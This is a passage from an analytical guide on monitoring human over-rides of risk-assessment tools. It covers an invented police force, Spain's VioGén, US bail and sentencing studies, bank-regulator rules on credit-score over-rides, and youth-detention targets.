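The invented force's most common reason for lowering a band is "physical incapacity", and many different officers use it. The committee suspects that the tool needs a health factor, but the reason codes cannot show whether it does, because officers enter a code only when they over-ride. About 50 people in the high band each year are seriously ill or injured. Officers lower the band for 20 of them, and the other 30 have no code.

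The force therefore starts to record whether a doctor has confirmed a serious illness or injury for each person in the high band, and it does this before an officer makes any decision about them. After four years it can compare 200 ill or injured people with 1,000 others. It counts everyone under their original score, even if an officer lowered it.

| Original score | Ill or injured, reoffended within a year | Others, reoffended within a year |
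|---|---|---|
| 60 to 99 | 20 of 120 (17%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |
| 100 or more | 22 of 80 (28%) | 170 of 400 (43%) |
| All | 42 of 200 (21%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) |

The overall difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range of about 8 to 20, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also appears at both levels of score, so it cannot be explained simply by the ill and injured people having lower scores. If 70 of the 200 had reoffended, the same 35 per cent as everyone else, the officers would have been making the same mistake as one another, and the committee should have told them to stop these over-rides.

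Supervision could still have affected the result, because officers lowered 80 of the 200 ill or injured people and visited them less often. The analyst can check this by looking only at people who stayed in the high band, who all had the same weekly visits and curfew. Suppose 26 of the 120 ill or injured people in that band reoffended (22 per cent), compared with 331 of the other 900 people in it (37 per cent). The difference is about as large as before, so supervision does not explain it.

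Changing the formula would be better than having the force write a policy over-ride that moves every ill or injured person from high to medium. Such an over-ride would be too generous to those who scored 100 or more, because 28 per cent of them reoffended, compared with 15 per cent of the people whom the tool had put in the medium band. Ill and injured people reoffended at about 0.6 times the rate of others, so the developers could multiply this group's estimated risk by 0.6. Callum's estimate would fall from 0.55 to 0.33 and his score from 66 to 40, putting him in the medium band, as the sergeant had done. Someone who scored 110 would fall to 66 and stay in the high band.

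The developers should test the new formula on cases they did not use to choose the 0.6, since a number chosen to fit a set of data will fit that data fairly well. The new formula predicts that 10 or 11 of the next 50 ill or injured people will reoffend, and the old one predicts 17 or 18. The developers would have good reason to adopt the change if about 10 reoffended, but reason to wait another year if 14 did.

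Once the tool includes health, officers should rarely need to lower a band because of it. If they still do so as often as before, they will be counting the same health problems twice. The health field also needs an end date, or Callum's score will stay reduced after he has recovered enough to climb through windows again.

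## Can a low over-ride rate hide a problem, and does monitoring change behaviour?

Suppose officers in the invented force had moved only 1 of the 300 people in the high band to a lower one, instead of 45. About 50 of the 300 were seriously ill or injured, and officers would have put nearly all of them under a curfew without asking whether they needed one. The committee might still have concluded from the low over-ride rate that the tool was working well.

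A downward over-ride rate near zero has five common explanations. Officers may rarely know anything the tool has missed. They may accept scores without checking them, which psychologists call automation bias. They may fear blame if someone whose score they lowered commits a serious crime. Getting approval may take so much work that they don't ask for it. Or a rule may forbid them to lower any score.

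| Explanation | Upward over-rides | What else the committee would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses little | also rare | experienced officers who read the files without the score would lower few people |
| Automation bias | also rare | officers confirm scores quickly and accept wrong ones in a test |
| Fear of blame | common | officers lower people in an anonymous exercise but not in real cases |
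| Burdensome approval | rare if they need the same approval | over-rides increase when the force shortens the form |
| A rule against lowering | any rate | the downward rate is exactly zero for every officer |

The first explanation can hold even if the tool is imperfect. If 18 of 30 people in the high band would stay out of trouble, but nothing in their files or behaviour distinguishes them from the other 12, officers have no good reason to move anyone to a lower band.

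The upward rate is the easiest clue to check, because the committee already has it. US federal probation officers lowered only 0.14 per cent of eligible ratings, but even excluding policy over-rides, they raised about 50 people's ratings for every one they lowered. They needed a supervisor's approval to raise or lower a rating. Officers who accepted the computer's rating every time, or avoided over-rides because of the paperwork, would not have raised so many. The pattern fits better with fear of blame, a sincere belief that the tool was too lenient, or supervisors who approved increases more readily than reductions.

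### Do officers check the score?

Software can record how long an officer spends on a case before confirming the band. A short time may mean that the officer was careless, or that they had read the file the day before or already knew the person. A more useful measure is the difference between the time each officer spends on easy cases and on cases where the score and the file seem to conflict, such as a high score for a man in a wheelchair. An officer who takes 5 minutes over easy cases and 15 over conflicting ones has probably noticed the conflict, while one who takes 2 minutes over both probably hasn't.

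A direct test is to give officers some wrong scores. The force should use closed cases for this, because a false score in a live case could put someone under a curfew or leave a victim without protection. Suppose it chooses 30 old files of people who belonged in the medium band, and each of its 30 officers reads all of them. For each officer, ten files have the correct score, ten have a score that wrongly puts the person in the high band, and ten have no score. The force rotates these versions among officers so that each file appears equally often in all three. This gives 300 decisions for each version. Three forces might get results like these.

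| Share of people whom officers placed in the medium band | No score | Correct score | Wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force 1 | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| Force 2 | 80% | 95% | 10% |
| Force 3 | 15% | 90% | 10% |

Officers in the first force mostly noticed the mistakes. Those in the second could place people correctly on their own but accepted wrong scores, which is automation bias. In the third force, officers who saw no score also placed most people in the wrong band, so the files may contain too little information to identify an error, or the officers may lack the skill to do so. In either case, telling them to be more sceptical of the tool would not help.

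The test also helps identify fear of blame. If officers correct wrong scores in the exercise but almost never lower a real one, they evidently have the skill. The committee should then look at how the force treats people whose decisions turn out badly, and at the approval process, which the exercise leaves out.

The scoring error at the Allegheny child protection hotline was an accidental version of this test. Screeners over-rode wrong flags more often than flags in general, so they were doing some checking, but they still followed most of the wrong flags.

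### Spain's VioGén

In Spain, the police could not lower the tool's rating at all. The interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to assess the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, describes the version then in use. A police officer answered 35 questions about the couple and the violence, and the software added up the weighted answers to give one of five levels: unappreciated (no particular risk found), low, medium, high or extreme. The level determined how the woman was protected. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers discreetly checked on her from time to time at the lowest levels and gave her an alarm button at the highest.

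Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so the downward over-ride rate was zero and a committee could have learned nothing from it about the officers or the tool. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues also describe this restriction in the version used until 2024.

The upward rate was low too. Officers left the level unchanged in 95 per cent of cases, a figure that Eticas takes from a 2014 thesis. The ministry has replaced the questionnaire several times since then, so both the figure and the debate about it are dated. At one point Eticas also reports the figure as 95 per cent of officers, which is a different claim. The same rate could arise if every officer changed one rating in 20, or if one officer in 20 changed every rating and the others changed none, and any problem would be quite different in each case.

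Eticas concludes that officers treat the rating as more than a recommendation and leave the judgement to the system. That is plausible, and it cites a study suggesting that officers relied on the ratings more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. But 95 per cent agreement is not enough to establish automation bias. The officers fill in the questionnaire themselves, so one who is worried about a woman may already have given answers that produce a higher level. Officers also had no way to record that they thought a level was too high. If they thought 5 per cent of ratings were too high and another 5 per cent too low, the records would still show 95 per cent agreement.

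### The women who were killed

Lobna Hemid reported her husband to the police in Madrid in 2022. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later, as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) recounts. She might have lived if an officer had raised the rating. Counting downward over-rides would not have drawn attention to the case, because the police had not lowered the rating.

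Of 15 women killed in 2014 who had previously reported their attacker, 14 had a rating of unappreciated or low, according to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database. Nearly all cases have one of those two ratings, so this does not prove that the tool failed. In 2015, the earliest year for which Eticas gives figures, they made up 94 per cent of active cases. If the ratings had no connection with who was killed, about 14 of the 15 women would still have had one of them.

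So these deaths give no sign that the ratings identified the women in most danger of being killed. But fifteen deaths are too few to show that the ratings were useless, and women with higher ratings got more protection, which may have prevented some killings. The tool was also meant mainly to predict any new violence, and the ministry didn't add a separate scale for homicide risk until 2019.

These figures make it even harder to blame the officers. There were about 49,000 active cases in the two lowest levels in 2015, so very roughly one woman in 3,500 at those levels was killed in a year. An officer who raised one rating in 20 without special insight would have had a 5 per cent chance of raising any particular victim's level. To judge whether officers missed something, someone would have to read the files of the women who died alongside those of similar women who didn't, without knowing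 which were which.

ABC News credits Eticas with finding that 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 had been rated medium or lower. VioGén did not exist before July 2007, so the period must be wrong for at least some of the ratings. The head of Eticas, Gemma Galdon Clavell, told ABC News that the engineers never had data on what happened to women after a rating. That claim is too strong, because Eticas' own audit describes how the developers followed a sample of 3,907 women for several months to see who suffered further violence.

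According to the audit, the developers chose the cut-offs between levels to keep false negatives low at the lowest level, but also to match the number of women at each level to the resources the police had for protecting them. A woman just below a cut-off may be there partly because the police were short of staff. Accepting her rating is therefore not a neutral act, and an officer who treats it as a pure measure of danger is mistaken.

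### What changed in 2025

The ministry introduced a new platform, VioGén-2, in October 2024, and a new police protocol followed in mid-2025, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), makes officers responsible for the final decision, whether or not they agree with the system. Officers can raise the risk level if they see signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover, but they still cannot lower it.

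The protocol also abolishes the "unappreciated" level, partly because some women whose cases had that label went on to suffer serious attacks. Cases that would have received it now count as low risk. In 2021, 45 per cent of active cases were at the abolished level, and an officer who raised one of them to low made an upward over-ride. That change is no longer possible, so the upward over-ride rate should fall even if officers behave exactly as before. An analyst who compares 2024 with 2026 might wrongly conclude that officers had come to trust the tool more.

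The ban on lowering a woman's risk level has a reasonable justification. A woman can be killed if the police miss a dangerous man, while an unnecessary phone call from them barely inconveniences her. But protection takes up officers' time, and time spent on a woman whose level is too high can't be spent on someone else. The ban also prevents the ministry from learning when officers think a level is too high. If officers could record that opinion without changing the woman's protection, an analyst could later check whether they were right.

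### Can people oversee a tool at all?

In Spain, as in many other places, officials respond to worries about an algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that rely on this safeguard. These policies are based on the assumption that people can recognise and correct bad outputs. Green argues that most research on how people use algorithms shows that people can't do this reliably.

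Green thinks such policies can do harm. A requirement for human oversight makes a poor tool look safe, so an agency may adopt one it would otherwise have rejected. When the tool makes a mistake, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the officer who failed to spot it. In Lobna Hemid's case, for example, the ministry could point out that the police were free to raise her risk level, although they had little reason to think the ministry expected them to do so often.

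The evidence on over-rides supports much of this. Officers in the corrections studies mostly made ratings less accurate when they changed them, so a force cannot fix the problem just by encouraging more over-rides. But some people can correct a tool's mistakes. Screeners in Allegheny caught many scores that were far too low, probably because they could read the family's full records. Bail judges in Dane County made fewer mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than their tool would have made alone. People seem to do better when they have relevant information that the tool lacks and enough time to use it. An officer who sees only the score and the facts behind it can add much less.

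Another reply is that poor human oversight may still be better than none. Green would partly agree, and does not want to leave decisions to algorithms. Under Green's proposal, before anyone uses the tool, an agency would have to justify using it, provide evidence that staff can oversee it as intended, and get approval after a public review. Testing staff with wrong scores is one way to produce that evidence.

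Green uses "human oversight" only for the person who judges each output as it appears. A committee that monitors over-rides is closer to the institutional oversight that Green prefers, but the same objection applies, because the committee may reassure the public although nobody has shown that its monitoring improves decisions. The committee can reduce this risk by publishing its findings and any changes the force made as a result, including in years when it found nothing.

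### Over-rides that leave no record

If some of the tool's inputs depend on judgement, an officer who wants a different band can change those inputs until the tool gives it, instead of over-riding the tool.

Riley found this among American pretrial officers, who prepare the risk score and a report before a judge decides on bail. The study began with 26 interviews across 11 states, then added 48 in Virginia, where Riley also visited eight places to shadow officers and watch bail hearings. One officer said that when a defendant is close to the line between a recommendation to release and one to detain, the officer goes back to the answers on employment and drug history and will "play with it" to see whether the recommendation changes. It usually doesn't, and when it does, the officer sometimes, but not always, lets the defendant have the better result.

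This has the same effect as a downward over-ride, but the records don't show it. It is also hard to call it cheating, because the rules leave so much room for judgement. On employment, for example, one officer required 30 hours of work a week instead of the official 20 and ignored odd jobs. The state's manual lists past drug treatment as a possible sign of a history of drug abuse, but doesn't define how far back "the past" goes. An officer who is genuinely unsure how to answer may well choose whichever answer gives the result that seems right.

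Virginia also allows formal over-rides, with a short written justification, but tells officers not to over-ride more than 15 per cent of recommendations. Some officers stay under the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and describing "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances in a note to the court. If an agency formally over-rides 14 per cent of recommendations and writes persuasive notes in another 10 per cent of cases, it will report 14 per cent and appear to comply. In a pretrial service elsewhere that had no formal over-rides, the head had her supervisors' written accounts added to the papers that judges read.

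Riley's officers gave several reasons for departing from the tool. Some had a broader idea of safety than the tool, which predicts only new arrests and missed court dates. One thought that a homeless daily heroin user was safer in jail than on the street. Another was uneasy about a first-time arson suspect because there was no record to go on, and asked for a release plan with community services. Others worried about how a decision would look. They recommended against bail for people charged with rape or child sexual abuse, even if the tool recommended release. One of them preferred to recommend detention and "let the judge override me", so that nobody could blame the pretrial office. Another office printed a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation came from a computer and was not the opinion of its staff.

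Most of these examples are upward over-rides. Riley's interviews show that hidden over-rides happen and why, but not how often. Officers chose what to admit, and the first group came mainly from places that had won grants to reduce their jail populations. Officers elsewhere could hide over-rides less often, or could be less willing to admit it.

An over-ride rate leaves out defendants who never get a score. In one Virginia jurisdiction, pretrial officers suspected that jail staff, to avoid arranging interviews, were reporting that people had refused them. A judge may then take the missing score as a sign that the person did not cooperate. A committee should therefore also ask how many people should have had a score but didn't.

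### Finding them

Changed answers can show up in the distribution of scores. Suppose the invented force's tool also asked officers whether the person had a steady job, and that the high band starts at 60. In a normal year, about as many people score from 55 to 59 as from 60 to 64. This year, 30 people score in the lower range and 10 in the upper. If each of the 40 were equally likely to fall in either range, at least 30 would fall in the lower one only about once in 900 years. Officers may have moved about ten people out of the high band by changing answers. If they had recorded these changes as over-rides, the high-band over-ride rate would have been 55 out of 310, or 18 per cent, instead of 15 per cent.

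Before accusing anyone, the analyst should check whether the formula caused the pile-up. Callum's tool adds 40 points to the harm score for each burglary, so some totals are bound to be more common than others. Comparing teams helps, because they all use the same formula. Having the software keep every version of the answers is better still. The committee can then count how often officers changed an answer after seeing the score, and how often the change moved the person into another band.

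The Spanish protocol shows why every version of an assessment matters. Officers may complete the first VioGén questionnaire as many times as necessary within 72 hours, and only the last version goes to the court. The rule is meant to let officers replace "don't know" with real answers as they learn more. But it would also let an officer change answers to get a lower risk level, even though officers are forbidden to lower the level openly. There is no evidence that Spanish police do this, but it could not be detected from the final version alone.

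Visit logs can show when officers left the band unchanged but ignored it. In the invented force, officers moved 45 of the original 300 people down and left 255 in the high band, a recorded over-ride rate of 15 per cent. If 50 of the 255 got fewer than half of their weekly visits, then officers treated 95 people, or 32 per cent, as less than high risk. But some of the missed visits will be due to illness or staff shortages. If one team missed visits mainly to people who scored in the low 60s, while another missed them regardless of score, the first team was probably making its own judgements about risk.

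VioGén lawfully allows something similar. An officer can close a low-risk case if no court order is in force and the officer judges that the conditions for another attack are absent. The officer must have been in touch with the woman at least once and reassessed the risk after the first court decision. Closing the case ends regular police monitoring, so it may matter more to the woman than a change of level, but a count of over-rides would not include it. The courts also hear less about reductions than about increases, because officers who reassess a woman's risk during the follow-up send the result to the judge only if the level has gone up.

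### Who gets the blame

When a committee starts monitoring over-rides, officers have a new reason to avoid them. Evidence from bail suggests such incentives can be strong.

Albright found that the share of lenient decisions for people at low or moderate risk rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent, after Kentucky's 2011 law introduced a recommendation against money bail. Decisions about high-risk defendants hardly changed. Judges could already see the risk level, so the recommendation gave them no new information about a defendant and should have had no effect if they cared only about predicting misconduct.

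Part of the rise came from judges who had not looked at the risk level before the law required them to. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 per cent or so, the increase in borderline cases is 30 to 40 per cent. Leniency also rose by about 15 points among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, and judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low risk.

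Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the law if a released defendant committed a crime. By the same logic, a judge who releases someone against a recommendation would probably take on extra blame. Albright mentions a man who committed a killing after being released on low bail. The district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

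The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because Albright measured judges' decisions, not their fears. Judges may have felt a duty to do what the legislature wanted. They also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The practical lesson for a committee is much the same whichever explanation is right. Telling officers which decision is the normal one will make them choose it more often, even if they learn nothing about the person in front of them.

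Public scrutiny can have a similar effect. Angelova and colleagues found that judges more often followed recommendations to detain before an election, which meant they made fewer downward over-rides. They returned to their usual pattern soon after the vote. Misconduct before trial changed very little, so the extra scrutiny altered decisions without making the public noticeably safer.

Voters mostly hear about the released defendant who commits a terrible crime, but an oversight committee can read the reasons for an over-ride and accept that a sensible decision turned out badly. Officers have to believe that the committee will do this. If its first letter to them is about a lowered case that went wrong, they will probably draw the same conclusion the judges did.

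### When Congress watched only leniency

In federal sentencing, the United States has tried monitoring mainly lenient departures. Federal judges use guidelines that turn the offence and the person's criminal record into a range of months in prison. In 2003 the range was binding unless the judge found a recognised reason to depart from it, and many in Congress thought judges were going below it too often. The PROTECT Act, passed that year, required the US Sentencing Commission to make downward departures substantially rarer. Courts had to send the Commission their written reasons and other documents for each sentence, and members of Congress could ask to see them. The Justice Department also told prosecutors to report many of the downward departures they had opposed. The Act contained no comparable measures to reduce sentences above the range.

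Chief Justice William Rehnquist warned that gathering information on individual judges could look like an attempt to intimidate them. Critics also pointed out that prosecutors had proposed many of the lenient sentences. Prosecutors asked for shorter sentences for defendants who helped them with other cases, and in some districts near the Mexican border they offered shorter sentences in return for quick guilty pleas. Counting these sentences as evidence that judges were lenient was the same mistake as counting policy over-rides against the sergeant.

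Downward departures became less common after the Act. It is difficult to know how much of the fall the reporting caused, because the Act also gave appeal courts more power to overturn departures and removed most of the grounds for leniency in sexual offences and offences against children. The period was also short, because the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in January 2005, and sentences below the range then became more common again.

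A fall in departures also doesn't show that sentences improved. Guidelines express a view about how much punishment people deserve, so no later outcome could prove a particular departure right or wrong. With a risk tool, a committee can at least check some of the results, provided it doesn't treat a lower over-ride rate as a success in itself.

### Watching both directions

Suppose the invented force's committee reviews only downward over-rides, and officers respond by lowering 15 high-band people a year instead of 45.

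| | Before the reviews | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered from the high band | 45 | 15 |
| Of those, reoffended | 9 | 3 |
| Of those, did not reoffend | 36 | 12 |

The officers have not become better at choosing whom to lower, since 20 per cent of the people they lowered reoffended in each year. But the committee would see that the number of lowered people who reoffended fell by two-thirds, and might consider this a success. Another 24 people who would not have reoffended now have a curfew and weekly visits, and they do not appear in any figure the committee sees. Closer supervision may have stopped some of the six others from reoffending, or it may have made no difference.

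The committee should therefore monitor upward over-rides as well, with the same reason codes, approval and chance of a review. If only reductions need an inspector's signature, officers will learn that raising someone's risk level is the safe choice. The force can still decide that missing a dangerous person is, say, five times as bad as supervising a harmless one. But it should build that judgement into the cut-offs, where everyone can see it, so that officers don't have to infer it from who gets into trouble.

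A committee that monitors both upward and downward over-rides will still miss cases in which an officer should have changed the band but didn't. It should have reviewers read some of the files that officers left unchanged, with the final band and the outcome hidden. If reviewers read 30 of the 255 unchanged high-band files and would have lowered 9, officers may have failed to lower about 77 of the 255, though the sample is so small that the number could be anywhere from about 40 to 125. Reviewers should also read a similar sample from the low and medium bands to look for people like Lobna Hemid, whose rating nobody questioned.

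## What do existing rules and oversight bodies require?

Bank regulators have written far more detailed rules on over-rides than the bodies that oversee police, courts or social workers. In the European Union, banks that use their own risk models have to record who over-rode a rating and check how the loan turned out. Most rules for public services let practitioners over-ride a tool but do not require anyone to count how often they do so.

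### Lending to people who fail the score

Credit scores usually run the opposite way to police risk scores, so a higher number means a safer borrower. A bank sets a cut-off and normally refuses applicants who score below it. If staff lend to one of them anyway, bankers call it a low-side over-ride. This is equivalent to a downward over-ride, because staff treat the applicant as less risky than the score indicates. In a high-side over-ride, staff refuse an applicant who met the cut-off.

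The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, explained how to count both kinds of over-ride in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). A bank calculates its low-side rate by dividing the number of applicants it approved below the cut-off by the total number who scored below it. The denominator includes only eligible cases, as it does in a police force's downward over-ride rate.

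Some banks made their over-ride rates look low by sending all borderline applicants, such as those who scored from 190 to 210, to an analyst and not counting the analyst's decisions as over-rides. The OCC told them to count over-rides from the top of the range. Suppose a bank has these applicants.

| Score | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 190 | 300 | 6 |
| 190 to 209 | 100 | 60 |

The low-side rate is 2 per cent (6 out of 300) without the borderline cases and 16.5 per cent (66 out of 400) with them. The higher figure exaggerates how often staff disagreed with the model, since the bank had asked them to use their judgement in borderline cases. But reporting only the lower figure would hide most of the judgement staff exercise. A police force that let officers choose the band for anyone scoring 55 to 65 should report both figures.

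The OCC sorted over-rides into three kinds. Policy over-rides follow a special rule for certain applications. Informational over-rides are based on facts the model lacks, such as large deposits at the bank, much as the sergeant relied on Callum's broken legs. Intuitive over-rides are based on "gut feeling". The OCC did not forbid intuitive over-rides, but it expected banks to track how loans of each kind performed and to phase out over-rides they could not show to be effective.

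The OCC expected each bank to set its own maximum over-ride rate. What counted as excessive depended on the type of loan and on whether the model made the decision or merely informed it. A bank that had just replaced human judgement with a model could have a high rate until staff trusted the new system. The OCC also recommended keeping a log of events that might affect the figures, such as a change in lending strategy. In Spain, such a log would record that VioGén lost a risk level in 2025.

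Bank examiners could look for discrimination by comparing applicants with similar scores. For example, they might read the files of white applicants whom staff approved below the cut-off and Black applicants whom staff refused at about the same score, to see whether the refused applicants were as well qualified. This takes longer than comparing the two groups' over-ride rates, but it can show whether a gap between those rates has a good explanation.

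The OCC withdrew all of this guidance on 17 April 2026 in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). It issued a replacement jointly with two other regulators, which the Federal Reserve publishes as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The replacement does not mention over-rides. It recommends comparing a model's results with what happened and, if the model relies heavily on expert judgement, using outcomes to evaluate that judgement. The regulators intend it mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it.

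Lending discrimination is still illegal, so American banks still have a reason to examine their over-rides. A police committee can keep using the 1997 formulas because the arithmetic has not changed, but it cannot cite them as a current standard.

### What European banks have to record

A European bank can, with a regulator's permission, use its own models to work out how much capital it must hold in case borrowers default. If staff give a borrower a safer rating, the bank can usually hold less capital, so regulators want to know when and why staff change the model's ratings.

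Article 172(3) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013) requires such a bank to set out in writing when staff may over-ride a rating and who may approve the over-ride. The bank must also record each over-ride and the person responsible, and analyse how the affected loans performed, including the results for each person who over-rode ratings. An equivalent law for the police would require the invented force to calculate how many of the people whose scores the sergeant lowered went on to reoffend.

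A legal duty to analyse results by person ensures that records exist, but it does not supply enough cases to learn much from them. Suppose a bank analyst gives 50 borrowers a safer rating, and 1 per cent of borrowers with that rating normally default within a year. If the analyst judged them correctly, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the 50 will default in that time. If they are three times as risky as the rating implies, the chance is still 22 per cent. The bank would need several years of records to tell these two possibilities apart.

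The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for bank supervisors, adds more detail in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment defaulted exposures* (2017). ("PD" is the probability of default, and "LGD" the share of the money a bank loses if the borrower defaults.) The EBA lists these guidelines as in force. They ask banks to:

- offer staff a fixed list of justifications where possible
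- store the date of each over-ride and the names of those who made and approved it
- set a maximum over-ride rate for each model and act if staff exceed it
- compare how well the model predicts before and after over-rides.

The EBA lets each bank set its own maximum over-ride rate. It says banks should limit over-rides that lower the estimated risk but need not limit those that raise it.

An over-ride can go in the right direction but too far, a problem raised in a question submitted to the EBA. Suppose a model predicts that 4 per cent of borrowers in grade C and 2 per cent in grade B will default. Staff move some borrowers from C to B, and 3 per cent of them default, which is less than the model predicted but more than their new grade implies. The EBA answered that banks must account for over-rides when they match each grade's predicted default rate to past defaults. A police force could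 recalculate the reoffending rate of its medium band, including the people moved down into it, so that whoever plans the visits knows how risky the band is.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, explains how it applies these rules in its guide to internal models, last revised in June 2026. The ECB wants bank staff to over-ride a rating only because of information about the borrower's ability to repay that the model does not capture well. Banks should limit how many grades staff can move a borrower and what share of ratings they can change, with stricter limits on moves to a safer grade. They should also decide in advance how many over-rides would suggest that the model is faulty.

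The ECB expects a bank to tighten its rules on over-rides if they do not consistently improve accuracy. Over-rides made ratings less accurate in most of the studies of probation and prison staff, so a corrections agency that followed the ECB's approach would have to restrict them, especially upward over-rides, which make up most of the evidence.

The ECB also counts a change to the model's inputs as an over-ride. A bank analyst who replaces a figure from a company's accounts to get a better rating has over-ridden the model, even if they then accept the rating it produces. Police forces could adopt this definition to catch officers who change an answer after seeing the score.

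It would miss some judgements, because the ECB does not count an ordinary answer to a question of judgement as an over-ride. A pretrial officer in Virginia answers such a question when deciding whether odd jobs count as employment. For ratings that depend mainly on judgement, the ECB asks banks to have different analysts independently re-rate a sample of borrowers. Police could do the same with ARMS, the tool for registered sex offenders, because an officer can lower a man's priority there without an over-ride.

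### Why the police cannot simply copy the banks

European regulators are stricter about downward over-rides because, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439* (2022), people who arrange loans are "typically inclined to assign better ratings" in order to sell more loans. Supervisors therefore have to check that somebody independent of the sale approved the rating.

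Police and probation officers, unlike bank staff, seem more inclined to raise risk scores than to lower them, partly because they fear blame. A limit on downward over-rides alone would counter the temptation to lower scores in a bank, but in a police force it would probably add to the pressure officers already feel to keep scores high.

Overly cautious ratings also harm different people in banking and policing. A bank that rates a safe company as risky has to hold more capital than it needs, which mostly costs the bank money, whereas an officer who rates a harmless man as dangerous puts that man under a curfew. Bank regulators can therefore leave upward over-rides unlimited, but a police oversight committee has to consider the people whose risk ratings are raised.

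Banks can also measure defaults more consistently than the justice system can measure reoffending. In EU banking, a borrower is generally in default after being 90 days late with a significant payment, or once the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely. A missed payment appears in the bank's accounts wherever the borrower lives, but a new burglary appears in someone's record only if the police find out who did it.

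Suppose officers in each of two districts lower the risk bands of 100 people, and 30 people in each group commit another offence. If police arrest half of these offenders in one district and a fifth in the other, the recorded reoffending rates will be 15 and 6 per cent. The over-rides will seem better in the district where police arrest a smaller share of offenders, even though the officers in both districts chose equally well.

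The difference is one of degree, because "unlikely to repay" is itself a judgement. The ECB asks banks to check regularly that staff do not differ systematically in how they apply such labels. Police could similarly have two people separately decide whether the same incident counts as reoffending, but this would not reveal unreported crimes.

Banks have the problem of selective outcomes too, because they cannot see whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

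European banks can more easily check over-rides of existing borrowers' ratings because they see who repays, whether or not a rating was changed. They can therefore compare the ratings' accuracy before and after the over-rides. A police force that supervises people in the community can make the same comparison if it accounts for differences in supervision between bands.

### Limits in juvenile detention

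American youth detention is one of the few public services with widely used targets for over-ride rates. The targets limit upward over-rides, in which staff lock up a young person whose score was low enough for release. The Annie E. Casey Foundation reports these targets in its 2006 guide.

| Share of release-eligible young people detained | Who suggested it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | National Council on Crime and Delinquency, a research organisation | maximum |
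| 15 to 20% | advisers to the Foundation's detention reform programme | target maximum |
| More than 25% | the Foundation's guide | a warning that the screening system needs immediate repairs |

The Foundation did not formally require the places in its programme to keep to a limit. It presents the figures as working targets and gives no evidence that young people or the public do better at 15 per cent than at 10 or 25. The targets are useful for starting a conversation with a county that detains half the young people its tool would release, but a committee can learn almost nothing from a difference between 14 and 16 per cent.

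Many places have been well above these levels. The Foundation found that rates above 50 per cent were not unusual just after a new tool came in. In New Mexico, staff over-rode 1,347 of 3,920 screenings (34 per cent) to detain a young person, according to *Facts about Juvenile Justice in NM* (2025), a summary from the state's children's department, CYFD. The 3,920 excludes young people whom staff had to detain automatically. The most common reason was "risk of harm to the community", which is about as vague as the "danger to others" code that the Foundation advises against.

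Nebraska's over-ride rate in 2013–14 was 45 per cent. An evaluation published by the Nebraska Supreme Court (2015) found that the tool seemed to predict accurately, but warned that so many over-rides affected the findings. A high over-ride rate can make it harder to tell whether the over-rides were justified, because nobody sees how the detained young people would have behaved if released.

A high over-ride rate may also reflect a lack of alternatives to detention more than staff judgement. Many detention tools recommend home confinement or a similar programme for middling scores. If the county has no such programme, staff may detain these young people by default, and each case adds to the over-ride rate. Training staff to trust the tool would not help, because they would still have no programme to use.

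A county can also meet its target without releasing any more young people. Suppose 200 young people score low enough for release and staff detain 50 of them, a rate of 25 per cent. The county then makes detention mandatory for a list of offences that covers 30 of the 50. Those 30 cases become policy over-rides, which leaves 20 discretionary over-rides among 170 eligible cases. The rate falls to 12 per cent, although the county still detains the same 50 people. The Foundation warns against long lists of mandatory cases. A committee that sets a limit should also monitor the number of policy over-rides.

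New Hampshire went further than setting a target. Its legislature, the New Hampshire General Court (1995), required a monthly report on children held at the state's youth centre contrary to the detention tool's result. From the fourth report onwards, the department also had to recommend an appropriate over-ride rate, which the law did not set. The law, last amended in 2016, covered only upward over-rides.

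### Permission to be lenient

The Foundation's guide encourages counties to allow downward over-rides, which it calls "release overrides" and describes as rather rare. It sets no ceiling on them. Staff might release a young person because the arrest warrant was a mistake, or because he played only a minor part in the offence. The guide also suggests that counties consider a policy over-ride requiring staff to release very young children, such as those aged ten or under, whatever their score.

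The Maryland Department of Juvenile Services includes similar reasons on its screening form, such as an offence less serious than the charge suggests. Staff who choose "other" have to explain it, and the form records whether a supervisor approved. The form lists practical obstacles, such as a full shelter or a parent who refuses to take the child, separately from reasons that depend on judgement. This makes it easier to tell whether a child is in detention because staff chose it or because the child had nowhere else to go.

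Some places write the power to be lenient into their rules. *Embedding Detention Reform* (2014), another guide from the Foundation, includes provisions that expressly let staff release a young person who qualifies for detention. But in King County, Washington, in 2006, only the court could detain or release, mainly because judges feared lawsuits if a released young person injured someone. A downward over-ride rate for intake staff there would have been meaningless because they had no decision to make.

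Detention reformers limit upward over-rides to keep staff from locking up too many young people, while bank regulators limit downward ones to keep banks from underestimating their losses. Neither choice shows which direction a police force should limit, because that depends on which mistakes its officers tend to make and how much harm each mistake does.

### Child protection

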